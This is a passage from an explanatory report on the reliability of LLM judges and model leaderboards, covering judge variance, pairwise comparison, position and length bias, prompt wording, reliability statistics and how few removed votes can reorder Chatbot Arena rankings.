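Anand collected about 350,000 judgments. Three prompt sets came from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, with answers from 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each). For a fourth set, Anand selected prompts on which different systems' answers had received very different scores. Its 59 systems included extra copies of some systems as a check. Nine judges each graded the answers three times on a scale from 0 to 5, using the same general instructions.

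The repeat requests nearly failed to test the judges' consistency because the service that relayed them was storing the judges' replies. At first, 99.8% of repeat requests returned the stored reply instead of a new one. Anand would have concluded that the judges were perfectly consistent if this had gone unnoticed.

Six of the nine judges were current models, in three sizes from each of two companies. Anand added three more: a deliberately weak judge, an older judge of a kind often used in published studies, and a duplicate of one of the six served by a different provider. The table shows the single-judge limits with all nine judges and with only the six current ones. It also shows how many judges are needed to reach a reliability of 0.8, a conventional threshold, when each judge grades answers to 30 prompts three times.

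| Prompt set | Limit, nine judges | Judges needed | Limit, six current judges | Judges needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 25 | 0.798 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 7 | 0.829 | 3 |
| Anand's selected prompts | 0.746 | 2 | 0.929 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 2 | 0.918 | 1 |

When the analysis includes all nine judges, a single judge falls short of a reliability of 0.8 on all four sets, however many prompts it rates. When it includes only the six current judges, a single judge can exceed 0.8 on three of the sets. Anand treats the six-judge analysis as the main result because nobody would choose the weak judge for a real evaluation. Restricting the analysis to these six cuts the number of judges needed on MT-Bench from 25 to 5, so a reliability figure means little without a list of the judges it covers.

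Even the figures for the six current judges are uncertain. The 95% interval is 0.68 to 0.87 for MT-Bench and 0.71 to 0.90 for AlpacaEval 2, so each limit could be above or below 0.8. The Arena-Hard results are based on only 17 prompts. All six judges come from two companies, so the results might not hold for judges from other companies.

The limit also depends on which systems are compared. On MT-Bench, more than half of the variance between systems came from the prompt configurations. Counting only differences between the underlying models lowers the nine-judge limit from 0.600 to 0.404. When Anand looked separately at ten leading models, differences between systems made up only 2.8% of the variance in MT-Bench scores, compared with 15.7% on Arena-Hard. For the close comparisons that interest developers most, the limit on MT-Bench is therefore probably lower than the table suggests.

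Better instructions can raise the limit without extra calls. Anand regraded MT-Bench answers with the benchmark's own template, which scores from 1 to 10 and includes reference answers for math, reasoning and coding questions. With the same eight judges and the same prompts, the limit rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed to reach 0.8 fell from 18 to 3.

The number of prompts one judge needs rises steeply as reliability approaches the limit for one judge. Under MT-Bench's own template, two judges with 30 prompts reach a reliability of 0.75, and one judge needs 77 prompts to match them. Reaching 0.78 takes either three judges with 30 prompts or one judge with 209, and one judge cannot reach 0.8 with any number of prompts.

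### How large are published improvements?

With one judge and each set's usual number of prompts, the minimum detectable difference was 0.41 points on AlpacaEval 2, 0.54 on MT-Bench, 0.61 on Arena-Hard and 1.24 on Anand's selected prompts. To compare these with the improvements researchers report, Anand searched for papers from 2024 to 2026 and found 628. An LLM extracted details from 312 of them, and 227 of those compared systems using a judge.

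Sixty of the reported improvements could be converted to a 0–5 scale, and their median was 0.28 points. Most came from custom tests whose error Anand had not measured. The best comparison is with the 17 improvements on MT-Bench, which had a median of 0.17 and were all smaller than 0.54.

This comparison probably makes the published results look worse than they are. The 0.54 comes from the panel of nine, which includes the weak judge. If the variance between systems stayed the same, using only the six current judges would lower MT-Bench's minimum detectable difference at unlimited prompts from 0.47 to about 0.29. That is still above the median improvement, but some of the 17 improvements may exceed it. Many papers also compare two versions of the same model. A judge that favours one version's style may well favour the other's too, and that shared bias would cancel out. Anand's results are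 good evidence that many published improvements are about as large as the measurement error, but they don't show that any particular improvement is false.

Papers often don't report enough for readers to check this themselves. Of the 227 papers, 91% named the judge and 70% gave the number of prompts, but only 46% reported any measure of uncertainty. The exact version of the judge appeared in 39%, and 20% reported whether the evaluation was repeated. An LLM coded the papers, and a person who coded 30 of them without seeing its answers agreed with it 88% of the time.

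### Does pairwise comparison remove the limit?

So far the judges graded one answer at a time. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval normally use pairwise comparison, so Anand tested that too. Four judges compared 12 systems with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o mini, on 24 prompts. They judged every pair in both orders, twice.

The single-judge limit rose to 0.986, with a 95% interval from 0.934 to 1.000. Leaving out models from 2023 gave limits of 0.954 and 0.974, depending on which answer came first. One judge was enough to pass 0.8 easily. Anand concludes that the low limits come from grading answers against a general rubric, not from LLM judges as such. Judges seem to agree much more easily on which answer is better than on what score an answer deserves.

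But the 0.986 also reflects how different the systems were. Their win rates ranged from 10% to 87%, with a standard deviation of about 28 points. The model-by-judge error had a standard deviation of about 3.3 points, which is tiny by comparison but large enough to matter for close competitors. If the systems' true win rates had a standard deviation of 5 points, the same judge error would give a limit of

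0.05² / (0.05² + 0.033²) ≈ 0.69

More prompts also can't replace more judges in close pairwise comparisons. With one judge, Anand reports a minimum detectable difference of 10.1 points on 500 prompts, and the formula gives 9.2 points for unlimited prompts. Adding a second judge on the same 500 prompts lowers the minimum to 7.5 points. These numbers are rough because they come from 11 systems with complete data. Anand's other estimates of the model-by-judge variance, from a single order or without the older models, put the figure for unlimited prompts anywhere from about 5 to 13 points.

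Anand also collected 53 published differences in win rate, with a median of 7.0 points. Of these, 70% were smaller than the minimum detectable difference with one judge, and 51% were with two.

Pairwise comparison also introduces position bias. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. If an evaluator always puts a new system first, its win rate will be about 4.3 points higher than the average of the two orders. Putting every system first wouldn't make the comparison fair, because the advantage varied between systems and reached 25 points for one. Judging every pair in both orders avoids the problem but takes twice as many calls. Only 16% of the papers in Anand's audit reported controlling for order.

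A judge can also consistently prefer one of two answers that it scores almost equally. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two OpenAI models compared each of 29 pairs of good answers 50 times and also scored every answer separately 50 times. On a ten-point scale, the average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yet about 86% of pairwise verdicts matched the judge's most common verdict on that pair.

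Yagubyan warns that forcing a choice can exaggerate weak or nonexistent differences in quality. Direct comparison may instead pick up small differences that separate scores miss, which would fit Anand's results. Repeated verdicts alone can't show which explanation is right.

### Using several judges at the cost of one

Running four judges on every prompt takes four times as many calls as running one. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) avoid this by rotating the judges, so that the first judge scores the first prompt, the second judge scores the second, and so on. With Anand's MT-Bench variances, the minimum detectable difference would be about 0.35 points for four judges each scoring 20 of the 80 prompts, compared with 0.54 for a single judge scoring all 80 with the same number of calls. Both models' answers to a given prompt must go to the same judge, or differences in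 the judges' leniency will add error.

Zhu and colleagues prove that rotation is the best way to divide a fixed number of calls among a fixed panel when each judge's bias towards a model is the same on every prompt. In their tests on MT-Bench with five judges, rotation lowered the variance of scores by roughly 27–40% compared with picking a judge at random each time.

Anand also calculated the best way to allocate a fixed number of calls when every judge scores every prompt. On MT-Bench, the best split is four judges and 30 prompts for 120 calls, and ten judges and 108 prompts for 1,080 calls. Running a judge twice on the same answer was never the best use of a call.

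The judges need to be different models. Sending answers to the same model through a second provider produced at most 5% as much disagreement as using a different current model. Five open-weight judges disagreed roughly twice as much across model families as within them, so several judges from one company are less varied than the same number from different companies.

Human raters face the same kind of limit. Anand analysed SummEval, a dataset in which three experts and five crowdworkers rated summaries from 16 systems. The ratio of rater-by-system variance to variance between systems was 0.34 for experts and 0.67 for crowdworkers, compared with 0.07–0.13 for LLM judges. These ratios correspond to single-rater limits of about 0.75 for experts, 0.60 for crowdworkers and 0.88–0.93 for LLM judges. Anand warns that this older summarization task probably makes LLM judges look better than they are.

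A preference that all the judges share counts as part of a model's true score, just as a single judge's bias does, so a panel can be very reliable and still wrong. On SummEval, going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959. Rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.596 to 0.710, and stopped improving well before the panel reached nine judges.

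### Rewording the judge's instructions

Evaluators also have to choose how to word the judge's instructions. If some wordings favour certain models, this choice adds a term to the error variance that shrinks only when evaluators average over several wordings.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured how often rewording a judge's instructions changes its individual verdicts. The researchers gave 25 judges 880 items from four tasks. One pair of instructions was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They also gave each judge identical instructions twice, so that they could subtract its ordinary inconsistency. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, gave a summary the same coherence rating 99.8% of the time under identical instructions, but only 79.2% under reworded ones.

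| Task | Average loss of agreement from rewording |
|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Judging whether a statement is true | 5.7 points |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 4.5 points |
| Choosing the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 points |

Much of the loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which gives judges more ways to disagree. When the researchers reduced the ratings to high and low, the loss fell to 7.4 points. As in Anand's study, choosing between two answers gave steadier results than grading one.

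These averages leave out judges that agreed with themselves less than 90% of the time on a task, because an already inconsistent judge has less agreement to lose. After allowing for similarities between models from the same company, Bellibatlu and colleagues could show a loss of more than 2 points only for coherence and factual accuracy. They tested no OpenAI models, and nobody independently checked that the paired instructions describe the same judgment. They had withdrawn an earlier version of the benchmark, in which the correct answer always came first in pairwise items.

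As with reruns, changed verdicts can cancel out and barely affect the comparison between models. When Yorke told GPT-4.1 to put accuracy first, the outcome changed on 26.9% of prompts, about 7 points more than reruns alone would explain, but the overall score moved by only half a point. Only the setups without reasoning moved the score much.

Wording may matter mostly because it affects some judges differently from others. Messing had three judges assess 141 responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, under five wordings. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall safety score, wording alone for less than 0.5%, and the combination of wording and judge for 12.4%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would halve the standard error but require nine times as many judgments. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), a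 study in several languages, found a similar pattern, with the judge explaining 8.7% of the variance in scores, the prompting strategy 1.2% and their combination 5.6%. An evaluator who tests new instructions on only one judge could therefore easily be wrong about their effect on another.

Messing's 43.8% includes general leniency. Leniency affects the safety rate reported for one model, but it cancels when the same judges compare two models.

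### Which reliability statistics describe the judge?

To separate a judge's errors from everything else, evaluators need either correct labels or some variation in the judging, such as several judges or wordings. Some common reliability coefficients use neither. One of them is KR-20, the coefficient Zhu calculated for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on science answers. It measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers:

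KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σp(1 − p) / variance of total scores)

Here K is the number of checklist items and p is the share of answers credited with a given item. The formula has no term for the judge.

KR-20 was about 0.52 for both the judge's verdicts and the error-free ones, but this match was partly a coincidence. The same number of errors scattered at random would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.470. The judge's errors instead clustered in certain answers and questions, and KR-20 treats some of this clustering as real differences between answers.

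A judge with twice the error rate can get a slightly higher coefficient, because the coefficient depends heavily on how much the answers vary in quality. In Zhu's simulations, KR-20 was 0.451 with 10% errors and 0.457 with 20% errors, because the answers in the second case varied more.

Zhu found similar problems with two statistics that look like measures of accuracy. When an answer needed five of the ten checklist items to pass, the judge made the correct decision 92.8% of the time, but the dependability index was only 0.600 and Livingston–Lewis accuracy was 0.812. Error-free verdicts scored even lower, at 0.543 and 0.781. The dependability index compares squared distances from the pass mark, so it isn't a probability of being right. Livingston–Lewis accuracy allows for the chance that different checklist items would have changed the result, which is unrelated to whether the judge applied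 these ten correctly.

Zhu's analysis covers one judge and 180 answers to 13 questions, so the exact figures may not carry over to other judges. The main argument follows from what the formulas measure, so it doesn't depend on those figures. Zhu recommends also calculating any such coefficient on the correct labels, to see what a perfect judge would score. The table below matches common questions to the evidence that can answer them.

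| Question | What to report | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Does the judge repeat its own verdicts? | Agreement between runs | Repeat runs |
| Would another judge find the same difference between models? | Model-by-judge variance | Several judges |
| Does the result depend on the wording? | Variance between wordings | Several wordings |
| How often is the judge right? | Sensitivity and specificity | Correct labels |
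| Do the checklist items rank answers consistently? | KR-20 | One set of verdicts |

The single-judge limit does describe judges, because Anand used several of them. But it is still a ratio, so it rises when the systems differ more, as KR-20 does when the answers differ more. The minimum detectable difference avoids this problem because its formula leaves out the variance between systems. Anand could also estimate it much more precisely, with a margin of error of about 7%, compared with more than 100% for the variance between systems.

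## How far can a ranking of models be trusted?

Many leaderboard readers look only at the order of the models, which random error can reverse even when the judge is unbiased. Suppose most people prefer model A's answer to model B's on 52% of all the prompts users might send, and an evaluator tests both models on 500 of them. If the judge always picks the majority's answer, A's win rate has a standard error of 2.24 percentage points. A's true win rate is only 2 points above 50%, or 0.89 standard errors, so A will come out behind in about 19% of such evaluations. If the judge is right 75% of the time (J = 0.5), A's expected lead halves and A comes out behind about 33% of the time.

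In general,

P(better model comes out behind) ≈ Φ(−2Jδ√n)

where δ is the true lead over 50%, n is the number of prompts, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The table gives this probability for 500 prompts.

| A's true majority share | J = 1 | J = 0.7 | J = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 33% | 38% | 41% |
| 52% | 19% | 27% | 33% |
| 55% | 1% | 6% | 13% |
| 60% | Under 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% |

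If the true share is 52%, reducing the risk to 5% takes about 1,700 prompts with a perfect judge and about 6,800 with a judge whose J is 0.5.

A ranking of ten models contains 45 pairs, so some pairs will probably be in the wrong order. Suppose the models' true win rates against a common baseline run from 45.5% to 54.5% in steps of one percentage point, and each model is compared with the baseline on 500 prompts.

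| | J = 1 | J = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that two given neighbours swap places | 38% | 44% |
| Expected number of pairs in the wrong order, out of 45 | 8 | 13 |
| Chance that the best model comes first | 47% | 30% |
| Chance that the worst model beats the best | 0.2% | 8% |

These figures treat the models' sampling errors as independent. If the models answer the same prompts, swaps are somewhat rarer, especially with an accurate judge.

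### Why the top entry tends to be overrated

If all ten models are equally good, with true win rates of 50%, the one that happens to do best on the sampled prompts will lead the table. The highest of ten independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.54 standard errors too high, so with 500 prompts the top score averages about 53.4%. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. It also inflates the result when a developer tests ten versions of a model and publishes only the best score.

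The effect doesn't require equal models. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the leader is never underrated on average, as long as each score on its own is unbiased:

1. The leader's observed score is at least as high as the observed score of the model that is truly best.
2. The leader's true score is at most as high as the true score of that model.
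3. The leader's score therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best model's score does, and that second excess averages zero.

Larger gaps between models reduce the overrating of the top-ranked model because luck then decides first place less often. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, give figures for three evenly spaced options. When neighbouring options are two standard errors apart, the best option comes first 92% of the time, and the top-ranked option's score is on average 0.21 standard errors too high. When they are one standard error apart, the best option comes first 73% of the time, and the top score is on average 0.54 standard errors too high.

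A noisy judge narrows the measured gaps between models. If three models are 4.5 points apart and each answers 500 prompts, the gap is two standard errors with a perfect judge but only one with a J of 0.5. The leader's score then exceeds what the same judge would report on unlimited prompts by an average of about 1.2 points, up from 0.5 with a perfect judge. Attenuation has the opposite effect, because it makes the leader's true advantage look smaller, but there is no reason for the two errors to cancel.

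One remedy is to test the leader again on new prompts and report only the new score. Another is to move every score towards the average in proportion to its unreliability:

adjusted score = average + reliability × (observed score − average)

If the average score is 50%, the leader scores 58% and the scores have a reliability of 0.6, then the leader's adjusted score is 54.8%. Smith and Winkler recommended an adjustment of this kind. Ben-Haim objects that it requires knowing how the true values are distributed. The spread of scores on a long leaderboard gives a rough estimate of that distribution, but three models are too few to provide one. Neither remedy corrects for a judge's lasting preference for the leader.

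### Two votes out of 57,477

Chatbot Arena ranks models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to its visitors' votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so they used an approximation:

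1. Fit the scores to all the votes, and start with the two models closest to swapping, usually first and second place.
2. For each vote, estimate how much the gap between those two models would change if the vote counted slightly less. A formula gives this without refitting the scores.
3. Remove the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, then refit the scores to the remaining votes.
4. If the order has not changed, try the next closest pair.

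Because of the refitting in step 3, every reversal the method reports is real. The method can miss other reversals, since a group of votes can have a large combined effect even when each vote has little effect alone.

Removing two of the 57,477 votes in a public Chatbot Arena dataset swapped the first- and second-place models, both preview versions of GPT-4. In each of those votes, one of these GPT-4 models had lost to a much weaker model. Such upsets strongly affect Bradley–Terry scores, because a loss that a model had a 5% chance of suffering pulls its score down nearly twice as hard as a loss to an equal. GPT-5.1 preferred the GPT-4 answer both times, so the voters may have been careless or had unusual tastes, though one LLM's judgment is weak evidence for that.

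The number of votes that had to be removed to change the leader depended heavily on how close the top two models were. When Huang and colleagues first removed every vote involving the runner-up, it took 38 further removals. When they excluded the models in second to fifth place, it took 63.

Other rankings varied widely in how many votes had to be removed to change the leader. Removing 18 of 10,501 votes was enough on a web development leaderboard, while MT-Bench took 92 of 3,355. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench was more robust because it used expert labelers and carefully written questions. It also compared only six models, some much stronger than others. Rankings based on human votes were not consistently more or less fragile than those based on LLM verdicts. In a ranking of basketball teams, removing 17 of 109,892 games changed first place, so close contests can make a ranking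 fragile even when the results don't depend on anyone's preferences.

### What the worst case says about sampling error

The number of votes that must be removed to reverse a ranking does not give the probability that the ranking is wrong. Suppose model A wins 5,100 of 10,000 votes against model B. That is two standard errors above an even split, which is statistically significant, yet removing 201 of A's wins (2% of the votes) would put B ahead. If A wins 501,000 of a million votes, the result is just as significant, but removing only 0.2% of the votes would reverse it. As the number of votes grows, a smaller percentage can reverse an equally significant lead.

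Random removals had much less effect. When Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes at random, the leader stayed first in 77% of 100 trials. In the other eight datasets, the leader stayed first in every trial.

But randomly removing 1% of the votes is a very weak test, because the other 99% stay the same. It typically changes the gap between two models by only about a tenth of the gap's standard error. A survival rate of 77% therefore implies that the leader was ahead by only about 0.07 standard errors. If that were the true gap, a fresh set of votes of the same size would reverse the order about 47% of the time. A lead of 0.3 standard errors would probably survive all 100 trials, but fresh votes would still reverse it 38% of the time.

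The two-vote result mostly shows that first place was a tie, which an ordinary confidence interval for the difference would also have shown. The method is still useful for finding the votes that decide a close contest, so that someone can inspect them. Unlike the usual intervals, it also doesn't assume that votes are independent. But it can't detect bias. If nearly all voters favoured longer answers, no handful of votes would decide the ranking, so it would look robust.

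### Adding and reversing votes

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the method to added and reversed votes. On the same Chatbot Arena data, its search changed the leader by removing five votes, reversing three, or adding nine. Huang and colleagues needed only two removals, so these searches don't always find the smallest set. Reversing a vote is efficient because it takes a win from one model and gives it to the other.

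Oyarhoseini and colleagues also used a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model had to overtake its neighbour by enough that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped. On average, this took 13 times as many changes as just reversing their order. For 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena, for example, it took removing 19 votes instead of two, though 19 is still a tiny share of the total.

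The overall order was much more stable than individual models' ranks. The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. After 30 carefully chosen reversals, it was still about 0.985, so fewer than 1% of the pairs had changed order. Thirty random changes had almost no effect.

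Removing a whole model had larger effects. When the researchers deleted the most influential model on Chatbot Arena, along with its 6% of the votes, 28 other models changed rank, one of them by ten places. Many pairs of models are rarely compared directly, so the Bradley–Terry fit ranks them largely from their results against shared opponents. Retiring an old model can therefore reorder the remaining ones without any new votes.

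### Running the judge again

Ayyagari's study found that between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped between identical runs, and it also examined how those flips affect rankings. Four judges compared ten models with fixed baselines on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval and graded them on MT-Bench, ten times each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not complete AlpacaEval. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most consistent judge and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the least.

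For the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 5% of verdicts differed between two runs, but the changes largely cancelled out, and its top one, top three and top five contained the same models in all ten runs. On Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in more than half of all pairs of runs, as did Sonnet 4.6's top five. Even Haiku's top five changed in at least 36% of pairs, because two models were almost exactly tied for fifth place. A judge's flip rate is therefore a poor guide to whether the same models will stay above a given cutoff, which depends mainly on how close the models on either side of it are.

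A ranking that stays the same when the judge is rerun could still change with new prompts. Ayyagari tested this by drawing 20,000 random samples of the prompts, with repeats allowed, and using one run's verdict for each. Two neighbouring models counted as indistinguishable if the higher-ranked one stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of the samples. The table shows how many of the nine neighbouring pairs were indistinguishable when only the prompts varied, only the judge's runs varied, or both varied.

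| Benchmark and judge | Prompts vary | Runs vary | Both vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Arena-Hard, Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| AlpacaEval, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| AlpacaEval, Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| AlpacaEval, Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

For Gemini, four to six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking could not be told apart, almost entirely because the set of prompts was limited. Most of the pairs that could switch order on a rerun could also switch with new prompts. These counts apply only to these ten models, and a more closely matched group would have more ties.

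Ayyagari attributes these ties to the prompts, not the judge, but the test isolates only the judge's inconsistency between runs. A judge that makes the same mistake on the same prompt every time adds nothing to the middle column. Its mistakes still shrink the gaps between models, so more neighbours become indistinguishable when the prompts vary. The results show that rerunning these judges would separate few additional pairs, but a more accurate judge might separate many.

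### Replacing the judge

Changing the judge reordered the models much more than rerunning the same judge did. On Arena-Hard, the rankings from two Gemini runs had an average tau of 0.96, or about one of the 45 pairs in opposite orders. Tau between Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 was 0.64, or about eight pairs in opposite orders. Between Gemini and Sonnet 4.6 it was 0.42, or about 13 pairs. With only ten models, agreement that weak could be due to chance. Tau between judges was higher on AlpacaEval, at 0.87 to 0.96.

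The low Arena-Hard values may exaggerate the problem. A length limit cut off about 13% of the answers, and the judges may have differed in how much they penalized unfinished answers.

Ayyagari also listed 15 orderings expected in advance, mostly because a developer sells one model as better than another or public leaderboards rank it higher. Twelve held in all ten Gemini runs, but only eight held in every run of every judge that tested them. Of the other seven, three failed because the judges picked different winners and two because a judge's winner changed between runs. In the last two, all the judges preferred the model expected to be worse.

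Requiring every run to agree is strict, and ten orderings held when the majority of each judge's runs decided the winner instead. The expectations could also be wrong, so these counts measure how well the orderings reproduce, not how accurate the judges are. In one near-tie, Llama 4 Maverick beat Llama 3.3 70B by 39.6% to 39.3% on AlpacaEval, and Gemini reversed the order in four of its ten runs. More worryingly, only Gemini ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard, which could reflect a preference for its own answers or the effect of the unfinished answers.

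### Why search rankings stayed stable

Research on search engines seems to offer a more hopeful precedent. At the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), organised by the US standards institute NIST, assessors mark which documents are relevant to a query, and researchers use those marks to score search systems. Assessors often disagree, but *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) found that the ranking of systems barely changed when different assessors supplied the marks.

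*Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) reports a test in which three assessors marked documents for each of 48 queries. Of the documents that the original assessor or a second one considered relevant, both agreed on only 42% to 49%. Yet the average tau between rankings of 33 search systems based on different assessors' marks was 0.938. NIST's *Stability of Laboratory Tests* reports similar results with other queries, measures and kinds of assessors.

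Rankings can be this stable because much of the disagreement affects all systems alike. A strict assessor lowers every system's score on a query, which leaves the order unchanged. Different people also assessed different queries, so one person's quirks affected only part of the total. An LLM judge usually scores every prompt, so any preference it has for a particular model affects the whole ranking.

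The systems also need to differ enough that the remaining errors don't matter. Tau can be high even when many close competitors are swapped. With 33 systems there are 528 pairs, and a tau of 0.938 means that the two rankings disagree on the order of about 16 of them. Only 32 pairs are neighbours, so half of those could be swapped. Tau is a good measure of whether a judge can separate strong systems from weak ones, but leaderboard readers often care most about the order of neighbouring systems.

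Even in search, some kinds of error disturb rankings. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* cites simulations in which conservative assessors left the ranking stable but liberal ones, who judge too many documents relevant, disrupted it. Only about 8% of the documents collected in Voorhees's data were relevant, so a liberal assessor's false positives can easily outnumber the correct ones, as they do in safety evaluations of rare behaviours.

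*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) tested the result further on newer search systems. Eight researchers reassessed documents for 43 queries from 2019. Their grades agreed poorly with the originals, with kappas of 0.11 to 0.19, but the system rankings under the old and new grades still had a tau of about 0.9. Systems that used LLMs or had learned from their output moved most, and some fell significantly under the new grades.

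Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development against the same grades had fitted newer systems to the original assessors' opinions. They also scored the new assessors as if they were search systems, and the best existing systems did about as well as the assessors. Once a system scores that well, a higher score may only mean that it matches one person's idea of relevance more closely.

Voorhees treated rankings with a tau of at least 0.9 as equivalent and those with a tau below 0.8 as noticeably different. LLM assessors have had mixed results by this standard. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) reports values of 0.90 to 0.93, while *NormasTCU* (2026) reports 0.79 to 0.87 for several LLM assessors, based on rankings of 15 search systems by one measure.

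Voorhees's finding should apply to language models when the gaps between them are wide and the judge's errors don't depend on which model wrote the answer. It is little reason to trust the order of neighbouring models on a leaderboard, or a ranking from a judge that may prefer one model's style.

### Reporting ranks with their uncertainty

A leaderboard can show uncertainty by letting models share a rank. Huang and colleagues describe the rule that Chatbot Arena uses:

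rank = 1 + number of models whose confidence interval lies entirely above this model's interval

A model's worst plausible rank is the total number of models minus the number whose intervals lie entirely below its own. The table applies both rules to five invented models, each with a margin of error of 4 points.

| Model | Score | Interval | Rank under the rule | Plausible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
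| A | 58 | 54–62 | 1 | 1–3 |
| B | 56 | 52–60 | 1 | 1–4 |
| C | 53 | 49–57 | 1 | 1–4 |
| D | 49 | 45–53 | 2 | 2–5 |
| E | 44 | 40–48 | 4 | 4–5 |

The range is more informative than the shared rank. A and C are tied, and so are C and D, but A is clearly ahead of D. Sorting the models into separate tied groups cannot show all three of these relationships.

Checking whether two models' confidence intervals overlap produces too many ties. If the scores are independent and have equal margins of error, they must differ by about 41% more than a direct test of the difference would require. If the models answered the same prompts, the excess is usually even larger. Ayyagari recommends a paired comparison like Miller's, which treats two models as tied if the confidence interval for their average difference includes zero. Checking only whether each model beats the baseline produces too few ties. Models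 with win rates of 80% and 78% both clearly beat it, but either could be the better one.

Ten equally good models would produce about two significant differences among their 45 pairs at the 5% level, so a full ranking needs a correction for multiple comparisons. The intervals also apply only to the judge that produced the verdicts. Ayyagari therefore recommends publishing results from at least two judges from different model families. If a model ranks between first and third under one judge and between fourth and sixth under another, showing both ranges is more honest than averaging them into a single rank.

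Ayyagari also asks for at least five runs of each judge. This is a sensible way to check how consistent a new judge is, but in Ayyagari's data, rerun noise made at most one more neighbouring pair of models indistinguishable. New prompts or another judge are therefore usually a better use of the calls.

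## What if the judge's errors favour one model?

The margin of error on a leaderboard covers only random error. Suppose models A and B are equally good, but the judge's bias adds 3 percentage points to A's win rate. A's expected win rate is then 53% instead of 50%. Using more prompts narrows the interval around 53%, so A becomes more likely to show a statistically significant lead that isn't real.

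| Prompts | Typical 95% interval for A's win rate | Chance of a significant false difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43–63% | 9% |
| 500 | 49–57% | 27% |
| 2,000 | 51–55% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 52–54% | Over 99.9% |

With only random error, the chance would be 5% in every row.

### How bias combines with attenuation

This kind of bias arises when a judge's accuracy depends on which model should win. Let s_A be the share of prompts on which the judge picks A when most people prefer A's answer, and let s_B be the same for B. If A's true majority share is 50% + δ, then

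reported lead = Jδ + b

where J = s_A + s_B − 1 and b = (s_A − s_B)/2. A judge that is right 78% of the time when A should win and 72% when B should win has a J of 0.5 and a bias of 3 points. If the models are equally good, its overall accuracy is 75%, exactly the same as for an unbiased judge with a J of 0.5. Accuracy therefore can't reveal the bias.

Together, the two kinds of error can hide or reverse a real difference. If B truly leads by 6 points, attenuation halves the lead to 3 and the bias cancels the rest, so the judge reports a tie. If B leads by 4 points, the judge puts A ahead by 1, and extra prompts make the wrong order more certain. Dividing the reported lead by J to correct for attenuation would increase the error here, because it would also double the bias from 3 points to 6. If J were 0.8 and the bias were the same, the judge would still put B ahead, by 0.2 points.

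In safety evaluations of rare behaviour, even a small bias can be larger than the rate being measured. Suppose two models each give harmful answers 1% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of them. If the judge also wrongly flags 5% of the first model's harmless answers but only 3% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes more cautiously, the measured rates will be 5.9% and 3.9%, and the second model will look a third safer than the first.

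### Answer length

Models differ in how much they write, so a judge that rewards length will favour the wordier model across many prompts. People sometimes prefer the longer answer too, so this preference is an error only to the extent that the judge favours length more than they do.

Padding is a useful test for length bias because it makes an answer longer without making it better. Yang and colleagues added the same harmless filler text to answers from LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs built to mislead judges. On their measure, the bias was 0.547 for the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges. The more accurate judges also changed fewer verdicts when the two answers swapped places, though the newest MiniMax model still changed 14.7%. Evaluators can cancel a position effect, like the 8.6 points that Anand found, by showing each pair in both orders, but this doesn't remove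 length bias.

Arawjo simulated a case in which length bias hides a real improvement. A student builds a tool that gives feedback on practice job interviews, then adds style rules that make the feedback plainer and shorter. The real improvement is 1.5 points out of 25. The judge favours longer feedback, and on 60 transcripts it scores the change at −0.08 points (95% interval −1.15 to 0.98). Over 60 repetitions of the simulation, the judge found an average gain of only 0.24 points.

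The student would probably trust this judge, because its agreement with human labels was 0.83, where 1 is perfect. Arawjo set the length bias to nearly cancel the gain, so the example shows that such a mistake is possible but not how common it is.

### The judge's own model family

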